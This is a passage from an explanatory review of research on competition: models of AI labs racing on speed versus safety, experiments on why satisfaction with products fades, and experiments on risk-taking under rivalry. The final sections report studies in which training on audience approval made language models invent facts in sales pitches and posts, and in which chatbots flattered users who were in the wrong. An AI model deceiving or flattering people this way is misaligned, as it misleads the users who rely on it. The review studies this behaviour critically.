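| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Firm races | 16.7 | 11.1 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. But the firms can change their choices later. If one starts racing and the other immediately does the same, the first firm gets 11.1, less than it got from pacing, instead of the 16.7 it would get by racing alone. The threat of a race can therefore keep both firms at the safe speed.

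Fudenberg and Koh's main result divides the possible hazards into three regions. With the numbers above, they are:

| Hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 3% to 6% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 6% | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the growth that both firms give up by pacing together, and the upper boundary is (1 − *g*)*α*. These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold.

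At a hazard of 5 percent, both firms would do better if both paced, but racing can still be an equilibrium. Danger depends on the frontier, so if one of two equally advanced firms slows down while the other keeps racing, the frontier moves as fast as before. The slower firm faces the same danger and earns less, 6.7 instead of 11.1. Each firm keeps racing only because it expects the other to race. If both expected pacing, pacing would be just as stable.

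Slowing down helps a firm more when it has a lead, because that firm controls the frontier until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh simulate a leader at the threshold that slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing. The leader avoids danger for a while but loses its head start. In their example, which uses different numbers from those above, the leader gets 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing straight away. Above the upper boundary, such a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that was certain to keep racing.

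Pacing also becomes harder if the firms are already well past the threshold, because they must then pause until safety catches up, earning flat profits while facing the same hazard. With the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would wait up to 3.6 years. If catching up would take longer, they would race forever, even if pacing would have been attractive from the start.

The firms pace only to protect their own profits. At a hazard of 2 percent a year they would race, even though the chance of disaster within 20 years would be 33 percent. Fudenberg and Koh leave out all harm to the public and note that firms would pace more readily if they took some of that harm into account. Faster safety progress would also make firms more willing to pace. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would reduce growth by less, and the two boundaries would fall to 1.2 and 2.4 percent.

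Real developers can also hide models they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh examine this by adding a lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then race in secret and, by the time its rival notices, have a lead the rival can never close. With the numbers above, pacing can survive a lag of up to 14 years at a hazard of 5 percent. At a hazard of 3.5 percent, where firms have less to fear from a race, the longest lag it can survive is only 2.5 years. If everything happened 12 times as fast, those limits would be 14 months and 2.5 months.

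Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model can respond to what they learn only by choosing how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to AI, where companies can change their plans many times during a race. But a firm that sees a rival's progress may still speed up, since racing remains an equilibrium in their model however short the lag is.

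### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. In the model, three labs each divide their computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

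| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that maximises the labs' joint payoff, so it needn't be the best one for society.

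Delay is useful in this model because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. Labs under a common rule accept another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent, which is what they lose by receiving their reward a month later. A racing lab demands a reduction of 8.3 percent:

- 0.25 points for the later reward
- 0.5 points because it ignores the harm its speed does to the other two labs
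- 7.5 points because a month's delay would hurt its chances of winning the commercial prize

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are the group's judgements about a scenario, not measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would choose to do so. The model therefore can't show that the contest causes labs to race this fast.

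The model's figure of 69 months depends on the same inputs and on leaving out customers. In the model, labs receive their whole payoff at the end of the race and earn nothing from customers along the way. This may be why the common rule reduces capability research to almost zero. A lab that could sell better models during those 69 months would find the halt much more expensive, so the best common pace would probably be faster. But serving customers would also take computing power away from research, which might slow down the racing labs. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 51 months.

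Gan acknowledges that it is hard to divide the blame for the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. One cause is the contest for the prize, and the other is that labs don't count all the harm their own research does. If speed stops affecting who wins the prize, 91 percent of the gap disappears. But if labs first start counting all the harm, the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so no single percentage is correct. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent.

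Adding labs speeds up the race here too. Going from two labs to four shortens it from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs respond by moving faster. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

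In the model, open publication slows the labs to the common pace. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capability, no lab could get ahead, so none would have a prize to race for, but each would still share the danger. The model leaves out that real publication would be slower and less complete, and that foreign rivals could read it too.

The models differ on whether one lab can slow the others by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, they might speed up instead. With three labs, if one slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't respond to a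 small slowdown. If one lab slows down a lot, the others slow down somewhat, but the industry still gets much less safety than it would from a rule for every lab.

### When competition brings delay or more safety

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each built an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now or test it privately and decide later. Private tests may miss a danger, whereas a release shows for certain whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Releasing early brings a larger share of the market.

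The two firms use similar methods, so if one system is unsafe, the other probably is too. Each firm therefore has a reason to let the other release first, because it can then see what happens to its rival's customers before exposing its own.

The firms' choices depend on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. If the risk is low, both may release early even when they would earn more together by waiting. At a higher risk, too few firms release early, because each hopes to learn from the other. If the risk is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they coordinated. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hurry when the danger to themselves is small and hold back when it is large.

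Similar technology can also encourage firms to rush if their private tests are already reliable. Each firm then has little to learn from its rival's release. A head start is most valuable when both systems turn out to be safe, because the firm will have a competitor to stay ahead of, and that outcome is more likely when the systems are more alike. Sometimes firms rush only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

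A firm can learn from a rival's accident only if it survives. It could plausibly survive a rival's chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, but no company could learn much from a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry. Choi and colleagues also count it as a loss when firms wait for each other to go first, because the firms would earn more if one of them did. However, a regulator worried about harm to outsiders might welcome the delay.

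Their model also shows how much of the harm a firm should pay for. Suppose a single firm keeps a quarter of the benefit from its AI as profit, and buyers get the rest as consumer surplus. The firm will release the AI at the right time for society if the law makes it pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would be too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. With two firms, this rule isn't enough, because each still wants to release first.

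*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a stronger case for competition. It considers one developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

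An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than it would if all of them coordinated to maximise the industry's profits. When their services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, two competing agencies use about 29 percent more safety data than if they coordinated, and five use about 91 percent more.

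That comparison doesn't mean that more competitors bring more safety. Competition also reduces profits, and an agency with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents. With the same numbers, each agency uses about 20 percent less safety data when there are five agencies than when there are two. The developer may also invest too little, because its extra training benefits every agency and it can't recover the full value through its fees.

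Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers errors such as offensive answers and bad advice. The main model also has only one developer, so the competition that improves safety is between its customers. The model is good evidence that market pressure *can* reward safety, but it doesn't show that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic does.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

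Much of the disagreement depends on who bears the harm. Tsoy's travel agencies bear the harm from their own accidents, so competition gives them a reason to prevent accidents. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would all lose everything in a disaster, but none can prevent one alone. Harm that falls only on outsiders, an externality, doesn't reduce any firm's payoff. Without liability or regulation, even a monopolist would have little reason to prevent it, and a race would make the problem worse.

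These differences matter because safety work covers all three kinds of harm. Tsoy could be right about invented facts while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about catastrophes. In that case, a company might become more careful about its chatbot's answers while taking greater risks with its most powerful models.

Another assumption concerns whether buyers value safety. Jensen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would buy a self-driving car that performed well but wasn't safe. In such a market, work on safety also helps a firm win, so the firm has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Armstrong and colleagues assume that any added safety slows a firm down. Neither assumption can hold for all AI products, and buyers can only reward safety they can see. A business can count its chatbot's mistakes, but it can't easily check whether the developer would keep control of a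 much more capable model.

The models also differ on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why an early lead in AI might last. User data improves the product, a strong model helps its maker build the next one, and customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. Distillation and the frequent changes of lead among frontier developers suggest that a lead may not last.

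Gan's results are sensitive to how much a head start counts. If it counts for half as much as in the baseline, racing labs devote 8 percent of their computing power to capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it counts for twice as much, they devote 95 percent, the model's maximum.

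## Experiments on why satisfaction with a product fades

A phone can stop seeming good enough because its owner has got used to it, expected more from it, or seen a better one in a shop. In ordinary life these tend to happen together, so researchers can't separate their effects using sales figures. In an experiment, they can change one and hold the others constant.

### Getting used to a product

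Enjoyment usually falls with repetition, according to *Bored?*, a researcher's overview for the International Society for the Science of Existential Psychology. In a typical experiment, people replay the same game or rewatch the same video and report how much they like it. Some of these tasks are very short. *Is variety the spice of life?* cites a study in which people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in about 11 minutes.

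Researchers group the causes of fading satisfaction into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own behaviour. A tenth biscuit is less pleasant than the first partly because the eater is full, which can't happen with a phone. But a phone's owner may stop noticing its sharp screen, or remember that the phone is two years old and conclude that they must be bored with it.

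In *Anticipating Adaptation to Products*, Wang, Novemsky and Dhar (2008) examined whether buyers predict that their satisfaction will fade. Buyers often don't, because although participants held correct beliefs about adaptation, they didn't think to apply them. When the researchers drew attention to how long participants would have a product, those beliefs came to mind and influenced their choices.

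The products included stereos and digital cameras, according to techpartner.news' *New gadget thrills blind purchasers*. In that article, Novemsky explained that people who thought about fading enjoyment shifted from expensive models with extra features towards cheaper, simpler ones. *The Influence of Anticipated Emotions on Consumer Decisions* offers some independent support. In its two studies, people's intentions to buy a product or take out a loan depended on how they expected to feel afterwards, but less so when the researchers reminded them that people adapt to products.

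These results support the claim that products satisfy buyers less than they expect, not the stronger claim that no product is ever enough. Buyers' mistaken expectations still help the firm that sells the next camera, because a buyer who forgets about adaptation every time will keep paying for extra features that soon stop giving pleasure.

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated the experience enjoyed it more than the others had predicted.

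The two findings are compatible if people ignore adaptation until something reminds them of it, and then overestimate it. Being asked about a film they have just seen strongly reminds them of repetition, but seeing a new camera in a shop does not. If this explanation is right, people may underrate the phone they own as well as overrate a new one, and both errors would make them upgrade too soon.

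### What a result has to beat

In an influential 1980 account, Richard Oliver argued that satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the buyer expected. This seems to imply that people can protect themselves from disappointment by expecting little. Cho and Johar (2008), in *Low-Balling on Goals to Regulate Future Affect*, tested that strategy in four studies, using investments instead of products.

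Participants saw a range of possible returns, chose one as their target and built a portfolio of shares. They then received a result, which the researchers matched to the target in the first three studies. Participants with low targets were less satisfied and more disappointed than those with high ones, although the two groups should have been equally pleased if they judged the result by their own target. The difference disappeared when the researchers showed participants their target next to the result, which suggests that people otherwise compared the result with the best they could have had.

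People with low targets had also earned less in that first study, which could explain their mood. The next two studies removed this problem by changing the range of returns people saw. A target of 11 percent was the high option for people who saw returns of 2 to 15 percent, but the low option for people who saw 7 to 20 percent. With the actual return held constant, low targets still led to less satisfaction. In the fourth study, people who met a low target earned more than people who missed a high one, but were less satisfied.

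This is a problem for the simplest version of Oliver's account, although a target isn't quite the same as an expectation, since someone can aim for 6 percent while expecting 10. Cho and Johar's conference summary also omits the sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how precise the results are.

If the finding extends to products, it favours the version of the satisfaction model in which expectations follow the best product on the market. A phone could then lose its appeal even if its owner never expected much of it. A firm also couldn't keep customers happy for long by promising little, because they would see better products from its rivals.

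UX Tigers, a site about user-experience design, advises designers to expect ratings of an unchanged design to drop, and to read a flat rating on a product under development as a sign that it has improved just enough to keep up. The satisfaction model behaves the same way, but this is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result.

A better alternative doesn't always reduce people's enjoyment of what they have. In the conference paper *Consuming Experiences Shift Standards through Attentional Collapse*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) reported five experiments with potato crisps. Some participants predicted how much they would enjoy the crisps, and others ate them, with either chocolate or sardines as the alternative. The predictors thought chocolate would make the crisps less enjoyable and sardines would make them more enjoyable, but the eaters enjoyed them equally either way.

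The researchers think eating takes up attention and leaves little for comparison. When they had people eat one crisp every 45 seconds instead of every 15, the chocolate and sardines did affect enjoyment. So did slightly better or worse crisps, which are much easier to compare with the ones people were eating.

By the same logic, someone absorbed in a conversation on their phone may not think about other phones. But technology firms usually advertise a slightly better version of what people already have, and that kind of alternative did affect the eaters.

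### Upgrading without comparing

In *Comparison neglect in upgrade decisions*, Sela and Leboeuf found that people who see a better phone often don't ask how much better it is than their own, even though they say, without prompting, that the comparison is important. The researchers call this *comparison neglect*.

The researchers ran five experiments with real and hypothetical upgrades to smartphones and apps, according to *The urge to upgrade* (2016), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, where Leboeuf was a professor of marketing. Some participants only evaluated the upgrade and considered how likely they were to get it. People were more likely to upgrade unless the researchers explicitly prompted them to think about the product they already had or compare it with the upgrade. Mentioning the old product in passing wasn't enough to change this.

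The effect doesn't seem to come from haste, because it persisted when people put a lot of effort into the decision. They considered the new product carefully but overlooked how much it had in common with the old one. As a result, they often bought upgrades they would have turned down if they had followed their own advice.

Strong sales of a new phone are therefore poor evidence that its buyers found the old one inadequate, since many of them may not have considered the old one. Comparison neglect also weakens the argument that makers of durable goods have to outdo their own past products, as Intel does in Goettler and Gordon's model. If buyers often don't compare the two phones, a phone maker can sell a new model with a smaller improvement, or with one that only sounds large.

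All five experiments come from the same two researchers, and a prompt may influence people more in a laboratory than in a shop full of advertising. The price of a $1,000 phone probably also prompts at least some people to take out their old one and look at it, whereas a free app upgrade gives them little reason to think about what they have.

### Owners who grow careless

People can also take less care of a product they own once an upgrade is available. In *Be Careless with That!*, Bellezza, Ackerman and Gino (2017) argue that many owners want a better model but would feel wasteful replacing one that works, and that an accident lets them upgrade without that feeling. The researchers don't claim that people break their phones on purpose.

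They first looked at reports of 2,840 lost iPhones, which owners in 119 countries had filed between 2010 and 2015 on a website that traces phones by their unique codes. Reports for each model fell around the time its successor came out, even after the researchers adjusted for monthly sales. They interpret this as a sign that owners didn't bother to look for the old phone. But monthly sales don't show how many people still carried each model, so some of the drop could be due to owners having already upgraded.

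The experiments avoid that problem by assigning people at random. In one, 92 people each received a basic mug worth about $1. The researchers showed half of them three nicer mugs, worth nearly $10 on average, and told them they might be able to buy one at a special price. Everyone then played Jenga with their own mug on top of the tower, pulling out wooden blocks while trying not to topple it. They earned five cents per block and could stop whenever they liked. If the mug broke, they wouldn't get another.

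| Who took part | What the researchers measured | Upgrade in mind | No upgrade in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people with a new mug | Share who dropped it | 61% | 37% |
| 670 people imagining a quarter-full bottle or tube | Amount they would use, in standard deviations from the average | +0.19 | −0.17 |
| 325 owners of glasses or sunglasses | Neglect of the current pair (higher means more) | 5.89 | 5.49 |

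The two groups in the mug experiment removed almost the same number of blocks, about 13 each, so those who had seen the better mugs apparently chose riskier blocks. The observed gap was 24 percentage points, but with only 46 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 44 points.

In the second experiment, people imagined products such as shampoo, toothpaste and perfume. Those who planned to switch to a different product said they would use more of the old one than those who planned to buy the same product again. Both groups expected a new bottle, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. Neither group thought it was using more than usual.

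Owners also seem unaware that an available upgrade affects how they treat their phones. When Bellezza and colleagues asked 602 American phone owners what influenced how they treated their phones, only 1 percent of the answers mentioned upgrades. People were more neglectful of their current phone if their next one was already on sale, but how much they had paid for the current phone mattered much more.

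Participants in the mug experiment also rated how much they liked their basic mugs on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who had seen the better mugs gave theirs an average of 4.76 and the others gave theirs 4.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bellezza and colleagues conclude that seeing the better mugs didn't raise people's reference point and make their own seem worse. If they are right, people can take more risks with a product they like as much as ever, and a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect the change.

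That conclusion is a little strong. People rated the mugs after the game, when many had just dropped theirs, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest fall in liking.

The experiment with glasses is also evidence against the reference-point explanation. Some owners who imagined buying a better pair also read that they would give the old one to a friend or relative. Their neglect score was only 5.17, even though they had imagined the same upgrade. This fits the idea that people neglect a product to justify replacing it, and don't need to if someone they know will use it. But anyone who plans to give their glasses to a friend also has an ordinary reason to keep them in good condition.

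Harvard investigated allegations of research misconduct against Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, and she has fought them in court. A project called Many Co-Authors asked her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from. Bellezza and Ackerman both answered that Gino wasn't involved in collecting the data for any study in this paper. That is reassuring, but the project doesn't vet the answers it publishes.

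Shani and Shachar had found a similar effect in 2011 with shot glasses. When participants had the prospect of buying premium glasses, they placed a basic one higher on a metal rail, where it was at greater risk. Two sets of researchers have now found that people take more risks with a cheap object when a better one is within reach. It is less certain that they would do so with something as expensive as a laptop.

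### From minutes of use to years of ownership

Owning a phone for three years gives people far more time to adapt than listening to a song for 11 minutes, so a short task could understate how much satisfaction declines. It could also exaggerate the decline, because hardly anyone uses a product without a break.

Breaks can restore some of the pleasure. In *Mispredicting Adaptation and the Consequences of Unwanted Disruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2008) showed some people an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with its original advertisements and others the episode without them. A separate group predicted that the advertisements would make the episode less enjoyable, but the people who saw them enjoyed it more. People use their phones in short bursts between other activities, which may slow adaptation in the same way.

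Laboratory studies of repetition also provide little evidence about products as varied as computers and AI models, which can do a different job each time, whereas a repeated song has the same notes. A person who is no longer impressed that a model can summarise a report may be delighted the first time it fixes their spreadsheet.

*Deriving Happiness from Consumption* (Wu, 2019) proposes that people adapt more slowly to products they don't own, because not owning a product keeps them more excited about it. If so, the pleasure of a rented car would fade more slowly than that of a bought one. The same might be true of an AI subscription, although people may not think of software as something they own or rent.

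Averages also hide differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes a steady decline, a rapid one and a flat profile, in which enjoyment hardly changes. An average could therefore fall even if some people still enjoyed the experience as much as they did at the start. The flat profile is evidence that not everybody tires of everything, at least over the length of an experiment.

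In a pilot study for the experiment with glasses, Bellezza and colleagues asked 958 Americans directly how willing they would be to upgrade a product. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness was 3.6 if the product was intact, which is slightly below the midpoint. It was 5.3 if the product had minor damage and 6.1 if it had major damage.

The average was 3.6, but a minority might still upgrade at every opportunity. Those people could put a lot of pressure on a firm, because a rival can attract them without winning over the customers who are content.

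## Experiments on risk-taking and honesty under competition

A firm that fears losing customers to a rival can improve its product, but it can also take risks or mislead people. The formal models of AI races assume that developers cut corners whenever they benefit from it. Experiments can test whether real people do this, at least when a few pounds are at stake.

### Two companies in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step forward, and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. A Safe player earned 1 unit if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. An Unsafe player earned 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an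 Unsafe one, which was 1.4 more than Safe earned in either case.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Players could see each other's choices and progress after every round.

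These are a player's average earnings in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against an opponent who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at little risk. If both players choose Unsafe every time, they end up far worse off than two players who always choose Safe, except when the maximum risk is 10 percent.

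Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They also expected each player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices. The level of risk may have mattered so little partly because, as the table shows, an occasional Unsafe move is almost as profitable at 90 percent as at 60.

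The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and the difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But this version ran months later, and 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that adjusts for nationality and accounts for the link between paired players.

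### What predicted an Unsafe choice

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round on. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (its probability divided by that of a Safe one). Patterns found this way still need to be tested in later studies, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

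The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). That figure applies to players who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average. If such a player would choose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe move, this would rise to about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

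This resembles the equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model in which each firm races because it expects the other to race. However, the effect is smaller in the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe. The coefficient is 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to choose Unsafe.

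The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest regression, each extra step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Leaving out players' first moves made the estimate smaller and raised its p-value to 0.113. The estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

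The game's rules further complicate the interpretation. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units at no risk. A choice made for this reason would look the same as one made from fear of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When success strongly affects which strategies are copied, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent, or Safe at 90 percent, and then copy the opponent. This would make first moves important, and players in the experiment who started with Unsafe did choose it somewhat more often later. But the simulation fits the data best when it includes a lot of random behaviour, and the researchers designed the strategies after seeing what the experiment's players did.

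Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many of the Unsafe choices competition caused. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often when playing alone, since it paid more in every round. Unsafe players also risked only their own earnings, whereas much of the concern about AI involves harm to outsiders. People might be more careful if a mistake would hurt somebody else, or less careful because they wouldn't bear the loss themselves.

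The players were online workers, with an average age of 28, who had two minutes for each decision. The board of an AI company has far more time and expert advice, but it has billions of dollars at stake and investors to answer to, so it could be either more careful or less careful than the players were.

### Laggards who gamble and laggards who give up

Someone who is losing a contest might gamble because the safe choice can guarantee defeat. Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one turn left and can take either 5 points for certain or a one-in-four chance of 12. The gamble is worth only 3 points on average, but it offers the only chance of winning.

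Experiments on contests broadly support this reasoning. Fernández Domingos and Han review work that includes experiments by Nieken and Sliwka (2010) and Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), and report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets most of the reward. The effect also depends on the rules, gender and whether people won or lost earlier contests. Unlike the AI race game, these experiments rarely let risk build up over repeated rounds.

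People who are behind can also respond by putting in less effort. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz ran two laboratory experiments on the theory behind the inverted U. Participants paid for research that could move their technology up one step. The researchers controlled how much two firms with equal technology earned, and treated lower earnings as stronger competition. Because the researchers set the level of competition, innovation could not have affected it, as it could have in the British patent data.

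Stronger competition led firms that were level with their rivals to invest significantly more in research, and firms that were behind to invest less. According to the 2014 working paper (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues), the laggards cut back most when they had little time left. Rivals also spent less time level with each other when competition was stronger. All three results match the theory, which Aghion had helped develop.

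These laggards cut back on research, while those in other contests took risks, but the two responses are compatible. Research costs money now and may pay off too late for a firm that is behind. Taking a risk may cost nothing up front, and in the AI race game it paid more. A struggling AI developer might therefore reduce both its research and its precautions. The laboratory firms made no safety decisions, so this combination remains untested.

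### Training a model to win customers

Competition can also reward dishonesty. A company that uses an AI model to write advertisements has a reason to train the model on whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two Stanford researchers examined how such training affects the honesty of two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

For the sales task, the training worked like this:

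1. The model read the description of an electronics product from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches, with some written reasoning before each. Its instructions told it to stay true to the description.
2. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches, commented on them and chose one. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played all the customers, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
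3. The researchers discarded the less popular pitch. They then adjusted the model's weights to make the winning pitch, and the reasoning that led to it, more likely in future.

El and Zou call this *rejection fine-tuning*. In a second method, *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers repeated the procedure with campaign statements based on politicians' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. Each task used 1,024 examples for training and another 1,024 for testing. The procedure rewards a false claim only when the audience prefers the text that contains it.

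The trained models then competed with their untrained versions for the approval of simulated audiences, and GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. In El and Zou's headline results, a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

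Those gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3 percent more sales means winning 56.3 percent of the contests. The paired figures for sales and elections also combine results from different models or training methods. The table below pairs results from the same model and uses text feedback throughout.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Problem | Share of texts before training | Share after training |
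|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand, and even that is doubtful because it comes entirely from one of the three times El and Zou ran the check. The untrained model's rates were 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 percent, and the trained model's were 2.73, 2.54 and 2.54 percent.

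Qwen's social media result is much firmer, because its rates hardly varied between runs. After training, about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation, which the researchers defined as any number that wasn't in the source article. One trained model changed the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80. Llama also gained approval on social media, but its posts contained fewer invented numbers after training, so popularity and honesty don't always conflict.

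El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose as before, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The side effects of the training therefore depend partly on the audience the model is trained to persuade.

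Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent) in a test with 38 participants. This matches the gain with simulated customers, but it doesn't show that false claims made the pitches more attractive. The participants also didn't buy anything, so they couldn't return a watch case that was described as silicone but turned out to be plastic, or write an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims in ways that simulated ones can't.

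In Tsoy's model, travel agencies lose customers when their chatbots give bad advice. The seller in the experiment faces no such loss, so the experiment fits one-off persuasion better than a business that depends on repeat customers. The main comparison is with models that had received no further training, so some of the change could come from extra training on a model's own writing, regardless of which pitch the audience preferred.

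Still, the experiment shows how a company could end up with a less honest model without anyone asking for one. Model providers can choose to limit this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Do users want flattery?

A chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with its user. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, so if users like flattery, the models could learn to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

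Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

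The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave some people a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others a chatbot that didn't flatter them. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

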